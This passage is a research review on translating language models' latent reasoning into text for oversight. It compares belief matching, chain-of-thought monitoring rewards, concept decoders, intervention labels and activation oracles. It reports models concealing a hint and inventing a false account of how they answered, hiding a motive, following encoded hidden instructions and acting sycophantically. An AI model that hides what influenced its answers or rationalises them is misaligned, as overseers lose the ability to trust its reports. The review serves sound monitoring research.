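In the same test, the researchers varied the price of a can of soup in one problem, which changed how many cans a dollar would buy. For all three models they tested, a single vector averaged over all versions of the problem was closer to the true hidden states than the autoencoder's reconstructions were. Gemma's autoencoder captured some of the differences between prices, but its errors were larger than those differences. A translator for the problem about Carmen's puzzles has to distinguish a state that holds 30 from one that holds 50, and an autoencoder this imprecise would get little reward for naming the right number.

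The method would still have advantages over SIM-CoT, Heima and SELR. It can leave the reasoner frozen and does not need a worked solution for each question. Training could therefore include wrong answers and answers that followed a hint, which datasets of good solutions leave out.

The warm start would be harder with latent reasoning because Claude couldn't read the steps leading up to a hidden state, as it can with ordinary text. For the third latent state in a sequence, it could read only the question and would have to guess what the model had computed in the first two. It would probably write the usual next step, so the verbalizer would start by learning the same text as a decoder trained on written solutions. The warm start could instead use tasks with known answers, such as predicting nearby words, as Chalnev did for the cycle-consistent system.

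The reconstructor could also do some of the reasoning. If the description mentions 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each, a reconstructor made from the reasoner might work out 30 and include it in the rebuilt vector. The score would be high even though the description left out the model's multiplication.

Latent reasoning makes it easier to test a reconstruction, because the model takes each latent state as its next input. Researchers could replace the original states with reconstructed ones and see whether the model still gives the same answer, including when that answer is wrong. This would show whether the description and the reconstructor together preserve the information the model uses. The test is informative only on tasks where the answer depends on the latent states, such as open-ended arithmetic. On the ProsQA puzzles, the model would give the same answer even if the description were meaningless.

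## Supervision from behaviour, interventions and planted facts

Reconstruction rewards a description for how much of a vector it recovers, even if the recovered part had no effect on the answer. Other researchers have judged translations by what a reader would come to believe, what the model does next, what happens when someone changes the model's input or vectors, or a fact planted in the model's context. None of these methods needs a worked solution for each latent state. Written text still influences them through the choice of phrases, the model that scores the translations, or the model that writes the answers.

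### Matching what a listener would believe

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studied neural networks that play cooperative games by sending each other vectors. In one game, two networks each drive a car across the same junction, and neither can see the other's car. The networks develop their own code during training, so there are no examples of it paired with translations. People playing the same game talk in words, but pairing their messages with the networks' would not give reliable translations, because a person and a network in the same position may send their partners different information.

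Andreas and colleagues instead compared what each message would tell a listener. Let $x_a$ be the speaker's situation, $x_b$ the listener's, and $z$ the message. By considering which situations would have led the speaker to send $z$, the listener can use Bayes' rule to form a belief about the speaker:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

A phrase $z'$ is a good translation of $z$ if it leads to the same belief. The method therefore picks the phrase with the lowest average divergence over the contexts in which the messages occur:

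$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\,\big[\text{KL}\big(\beta(z, x_b) \,\|\, \beta(z', x_b)\big)\big]$$

They chose beliefs over actions because of a problem they illustrate with shapes. One language has a word for each of three shapes, while another has words only for "few" sides and "many" sides. A speaker describes a hexagon to a listener, who then pulls a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. "Many" gives the listener the more accurate belief, but in this game only "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever. A translator rewarded for the listener's action would therefore have to describe a hexagon as having few sides. Any translator of reasoning that is rewarded for leading a reader to the right answer could mistranslate in the same way.

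Accurate beliefs do limit how much a translation can harm the players' actions. Andreas and colleagues prove that, in an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, a translation with a divergence of at most $D$ lowers the players' expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2D}$. A divergence of 0.02, for instance, lowers it by at most 0.2.

Belief matching also treats rare phrases differently than cross-entropy does. In the earlier example, a hint changed 400 answers, but the written reasoning mentioned it in only 100 cases. Suppose there are also 400 questions without a hint, and none of their solutions mentions one. Solutions that don't mention a hint then accompany 300 hinted questions and 400 unhinted ones, so a reader who sees such a solution should put the chance of a hint at 300/700, or 0.43. On a hinted question, the latent state makes the hint certain. Considering only beliefs about the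 hint, a solution that doesn't mention it has a divergence of $\ln(700/300) \approx 0.85$, and a text that does has a divergence of zero. A translator that matches beliefs would therefore mention the hint on every hinted question, although only a quarter of the labels do. Andreas and colleagues prove a related result. If one group of people uses phrases that match the network's messages exactly, the method finds those phrases however rare they are.

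Belief matching had modest results in the driving game. A simulated human listener had to choose which of two situations a translated message came from, and was right 57% of the time. The listener was right 50% of the time with random translations, and 45% when the translation was the phrase most often used in similar situations. When two networks shared a code, the listener was right 85% of the time. Belief matching also beat both alternatives in simpler games about colours and birds.

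The main limitation for latent reasoning is that the beliefs concern the speaker's situation, not how the speaker got from that situation to the message. Suppose two latent states both record that Carmen did 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each, but only one also records the product, 30. A listener would learn the same thing about the question from either state, so they would get the same translation. The method could show that the prompt contained a hint, but not whether the model had done the multiplication. It also chooses from a fixed list of phrases that people used, so it can't report anything nobody in the training data mentioned.

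### Rewarding what an earlier model finds likely

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes a translator for models whose reasoning people cannot read, either because it takes place in vectors or because the model has developed its own way of writing. The plan uses three models. The first is the reasoner. The second, $B$, is an earlier version of the reasoner, from before the reinforcement learning that might have made its reasoning unreadable. The third is the translator, which starts as a copy of the reasoner. It receives the question $x$, the reasoner's unreadable reasoning and the answer $a$, and writes a new chain of thought $c$. Its reward depends on how likely $B$ would have been to write that text and then give that answer:

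$$\log p_B(c, a \mid x) = \log p_B(c \mid x) + \log p_B(a \mid x, c)$$

Schulz uses perplexity, which averages this quantity over the tokens. The first term favours text that $B$ might have written, and the second favours text that leads to the reasoner's answer. Schulz expects this to discourage private codes, irrelevant padding and reasoning that points to a different answer.

But the reasoner's reasoning does not appear in the formula. For a given question and answer, the highest reward goes to whatever text $B$ scores as most natural on the way to that answer, regardless of how the reasoner reached it. Training therefore rewards the translator for using the original reasoning only if this helps it find such a text.

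Suppose a user says the answer to Carmen's problem might be 65, and the reasoner answers 65 only because of that suggestion. The true account is "The user suggested 65, so the answer is 65." A rationalisation could misread 8 sudokus as 7 and write 3 × 10 = 30, 7 × 5 = 35 and 30 + 35 = 65. The scores below use invented but plausible probabilities.

| Account | $B$'s probability of writing it | $B$'s probability of then answering 65 | Log of the product |
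|---|---|---|---|
| True account | 0.00001 | 0.99 | −11.52 |
| Rationalisation | 0.001 | 0.98 | −6.93 |

The rationalisation is about 100 times as likely, and it would also have lower perplexity if the two texts were the same length. Making the answer certain would add only 0.01 to the true account's score. The true account would score higher than the rationalisation if $B$ readily admitted to following hints, as some of the models in Young's tests do. The translator therefore still picks up $B$'s habits of written reasoning, even though no one writes labels for it.

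Schulz acknowledges that the reward may not capture the reasoner's actual reasoning. Schulz is optimistic partly because the translator cannot plan before it writes, so it may begin by reporting what it finds in the reasoning and only later learn something more elaborate. That could help early in training, but the reward would still favour the rationalisation. Schulz also warns that a translator copied from the reasoner might share any preference the reasoner has for hiding its reasoning. Starting from $B$ would avoid this, but the translator would then start without an understanding of the reasoner's code.

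The proposal includes a test but no results. Researchers would teach a model to replace certain words with others in its reasoning, then check whether the translator restored the originals. Success would show that the translator can decode a simple cipher, but it would not settle the problem in the table, because the true translation of a word-replacement code is also the most natural one for $B$.

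### Predicting what the model does

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a translator to predict behaviour, which is easier to check than reasons. An encoder reads vectors from the middle of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scores each vector against 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 with the highest scores. A decoder, which is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trained weights, receives those concepts and a question about the model. The encoder never sees the question, so it must pass on information useful for many questions. People can inspect the concepts behind a surprising answer.

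Training starts with ordinary web text, divided into passages of three 16-token parts. Llama reads the first two parts, the encoder reads Llama's vectors for the second, and the decoder has to predict the third. If $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the third part and $E(a)$ is the encoder's output, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p_D(s_t \mid s_{<t}, E(a))$$

The first stage trains the decoder to predict the real continuation of the passage. The decoder could do much of this by recovering the second part of the passage from the vectors. Huang and colleagues also tried training it to match Llama's own predictions instead, but this worked slightly worse.

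The second stage uses Llama's behaviour more directly. The decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's job or marital status. The labels contain no written reasoning. They come from a dataset that keeps a conversation only if Llama's answers to several questions all fit the same assumption. The decoder could also answer questions about gender and age, which Huang and colleagues left out of this stage.

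Huang and colleagues then tested the decoder on a hint that Llama concealed. They asked Llama for prime numbers from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, which it did not know, and supplied each answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked Llama afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever way of computing primes. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did, and did best when it read the full vectors instead of 16 concepts.

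A translator should correct this kind of omission, but the test was easy in one respect. Llama had no other way to get the answer, so anyone who knew the hint was there could infer that Llama had used it. The decoder read vectors from the message containing the hint, so it could have passed just by recovering the phrase "top-secret shortcut". A harder test would include questions that Llama could answer without the hint, so that the hint changed only some of its answers.

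An experiment on decimals gives better evidence that the decoder reads something the text does not contain. Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts the model was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Dates do seem to contribute to the error, since earlier research had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected it. This makes it less likely that the decoder mentioned dates simply because 9.11 looks like one.

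No such check was available when the decoder explained refusals. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, and a concept connected with legal matters was highly active in 48 of 50 cases. This is evidence that Llama represented a legal concept, but not that it refused because of legal liability. A decoder trained to predict refusals would get the same reward for citing user safety or legal liability, because both explanations predict a refusal.

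### Measured effects as labels

Interventions can supply labels that distinguish such explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) added lines such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded Qwen3-8B's answers with and without them. They picked the hinted option at random and balanced the data so that the hint changed about half the answers. They then trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B, the explainer, to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

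Labels like these reverse the result of the earlier calculation. If the hint changed all 400 answers, every label records the change. A translator that reports it with probability 0.99 now has an average loss of 0.01, compared with 4.61 for one that reports it with probability 0.01. Omitting the hint no longer lowers the loss, because the label comes from comparing two answers, not from what the model wrote about them.

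In a second experiment, Li, Guo and colleagues gave Qwen an unfinished sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of Qwen's internal vectors with ones from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the next word changed, for example from France to Italy. The explainer received the inserted vector and had to predict the outcome. The table shows how often each explainer got the whole prediction right.

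| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Effect of changing internal vectors | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time. After training, it was much better than Llama at explaining Qwen. Li, Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

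The hint result may have a simpler explanation. The explainer received the question and hint as text, with no vectors from the original run. As a copy of Qwen, it could have worked out what it would answer without the hint and compared that with the hinted option. Llama would do worse because it often gives different answers from Qwen. The trained explainer would still be useful to an overseer, but its score doesn't show that it can find a hint's influence in a latent state.

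The experiment with changed vectors is closer to translation, because the explainer had to read the vector to know which one the researchers had inserted. The output stayed the same in half the cases, so besides recognising Rome, the explainer had to learn when the change would affect the output.

The third experiment again used model-written labels, which were existing descriptions from an automated system. The explainer described which inputs activate a given direction in Llama's vectors. On held-out directions, its descriptions matched patterns of activation slightly better than the labels did, with average correlations of about 0.45 versus 0.43. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. A translator can therefore do better than its labels when their errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out. Omissions that recur in the same circumstances, such as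 written reasoning rarely mentioning a hint, do not cancel out.

These experiments used models that answer directly, but researchers could collect the same kind of label for latent reasoning. They could replace 30 with 50 in a latent state from Carmen's problem and record whether the answer changes. On the ProsQA puzzles, the label would nearly always be "no change", which would warn an overseer that the answer may not depend on the latent state. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's altered-question checks could supply further labels for arithmetic steps.

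Each label covers only a particular question. An explainer trained to predict the effect of removing a hint has not learned to mention hints unprompted. The result can also depend on the replacement used in the intervention. For example, zeros changed many more of CODI's answers than noise did. A label should therefore specify what was put into the state as well as the result.

### Instructions planted in the context

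Researchers can also decide in advance what a vector should contain. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, put an instruction, such as one to talk like a pirate, in front of a message. They ran the target model on both together and trained a copy of it to answer questions about the instruction from the resulting vectors. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues later tested this method, called LIT.

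The instruction is known, but people did not write the answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, an off-the-shelf proprietary language model generated both the instructions and the question-and-answer pairs. The *LatentQA* conference abstract calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

The model that writes the answers sees the instruction but not the vectors. If the instruction is to be formal, the model will write that the assistant's tone is formal, and this label will be wrong if the target ignores the instruction. These labels are still less likely than a chain of thought to omit an influence, because the question is directly about the influence. However, they describe what was in the context and don't show whether it changed the answer.

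*Activation Oracles* added two kinds of training to the LatentQA questions. One used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive, from seven existing datasets. In the other, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose vectors it received. The labels for that task come from the text, so they are always correct and researchers can collect an unlimited number of them. But predicting the earlier tokens trains the oracle in text inversion.

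The resulting skill transferred to some facts that were nowhere in the text. In one test, 20 versions of a Gemma model had each learned to give clues to a secret word without using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions given to it in encoded form. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

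Like the earlier test, a third used invented people, but it gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models found the right fact about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 found it 35% of the time. The scores may be low partly because of what was in the vectors. The open-weight models themselves answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

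These tests avoid one source of error in Anthropic's test on a version of Haiku that hid its motive. Each oracle started from the original model, not the altered copy, so it could not have learned the secret from its own weights. Finding a secret word is still easier than explaining an answer, because the oracle only has to report that the information is there. *Activation Oracles* warns that the oracles often guess wrongly and are not trained to express uncertainty.

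### Measuring inversion and invention

How much a translator can achieve by text inversion depends on how many vectors it receives. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had an ordinary Llama model answer questions from reconstructed text. It averaged 64% over their six tasks, the same as LIT, when the text was reconstructed from one layer's vectors at every position, but at most 31% when the text was reconstructed from a single vector.

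Giving a translator one latent state at a time, as SIM-CoT does, may therefore make text inversion harder, but it also encourages guessing. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles invented fewer details when they received vectors from more positions. When asked to explain why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one vector and 2.10 with the last 50.

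Bauer and colleagues blame some of the guessing on LatentQA's questions. They argue that many of the answers are hard to recover from the vectors, so training rewards the oracle for guessing when the information is missing. The questions are also about the user's prompt, not the model's reasoning. Their replacement questions, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, are about the second part of the model's own chain of thought.

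On the researchers' own tests, which were designed to resist text inversion and scored so that chance is zero, replacing the LatentQA questions raised the oracle's average from 0.244 to 0.310. Other changes, including using vectors from more layers and more training text from the target model itself, raised it to 0.435. A score for avoiding false claims rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. But these changes put written reasoning back into the labels.

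One of their tests gives the oracle vectors from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ as they should. An oracle can't pass by just repeating the tokens, and the new oracles improved substantially on this test. However, Bauer and colleagues also trained a comparison model that received the full text but no vectors, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this comparison only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match simple probes but never clearly beat them.

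They also found a simple way to filter out invented answers: ask the same question ten times and accept an answer only if at least eight agree. On the secret-word test, this kept 19.4% of the cases and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. The same filter would be harmful for a translator trained on labels that omit hints, because it removes claims the translator makes rarely, and those include the true one. If the translator mentions a hint with probability 0.25, at least eight of ten samples will mention it only about 0.04% of the time.

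A bias toward one answer can also hide information that an oracle has found. On a test of whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "no". Its probability of answering "yes" was still higher in the sycophantic cases, with an AUROC of 0.83. For questions with a fixed set of answers, an overseer should therefore look at the probabilities as well as the text.

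### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Source of truth | Reach beyond the training cases | Remaining dependence on written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching (Andreas and colleagues) | What a message tells a listener about the speaker's situation | New messages in the same game | A fixed list of human phrases and a model of how people use them |
| Reward from an earlier model (Schulz) | What the earlier model finds likely, given the answer | Untested | High: the earlier model's written reasoning sets the reward |
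| Concept decoders (Huang and colleagues) | Continuations of web text, then consistent behaviour | New user traits, hidden hints and injected concepts | Web text, and model-written descriptions of concepts |
| Intervention labels (Li, Guo and colleagues) | Measured changes in the output | New cases of the same kinds of intervention | None in the measured effects; feature descriptions are model-written |
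| LatentQA (Pan and colleagues) | An instruction in the context | Weak on facts learned in fine-tuning | Model-written questions and answers |
| *Activation Oracles* | Instructions, existing labels and nearby text | Some secrets and facts learned in fine-tuning | Model-written answers for part of the training |
| Revised oracles (Bauer and colleagues) | The later part of a chain of thought, plus nearby text | Better than the original oracles on most tests | High: written reasoning supplies the answers |

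Intervention labels are the only ones here that directly record whether something changed the answer. Planted instructions are easier to produce and can cover many more subjects. A translator of latent reasoning could learn from both by training on labels that state when a planted hint changed the answer. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be especially useful for models that reason in latent states, but did not test them on such a model.

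Such a translator would still learn only about influences that researchers had thought to plant. To test whether it could report others, they would have to leave whole kinds of influence, such as notes in a file, out of training and then ask an open question about what had affected the answer. A question specifically about the notes would name the influence that the translator was supposed to find.
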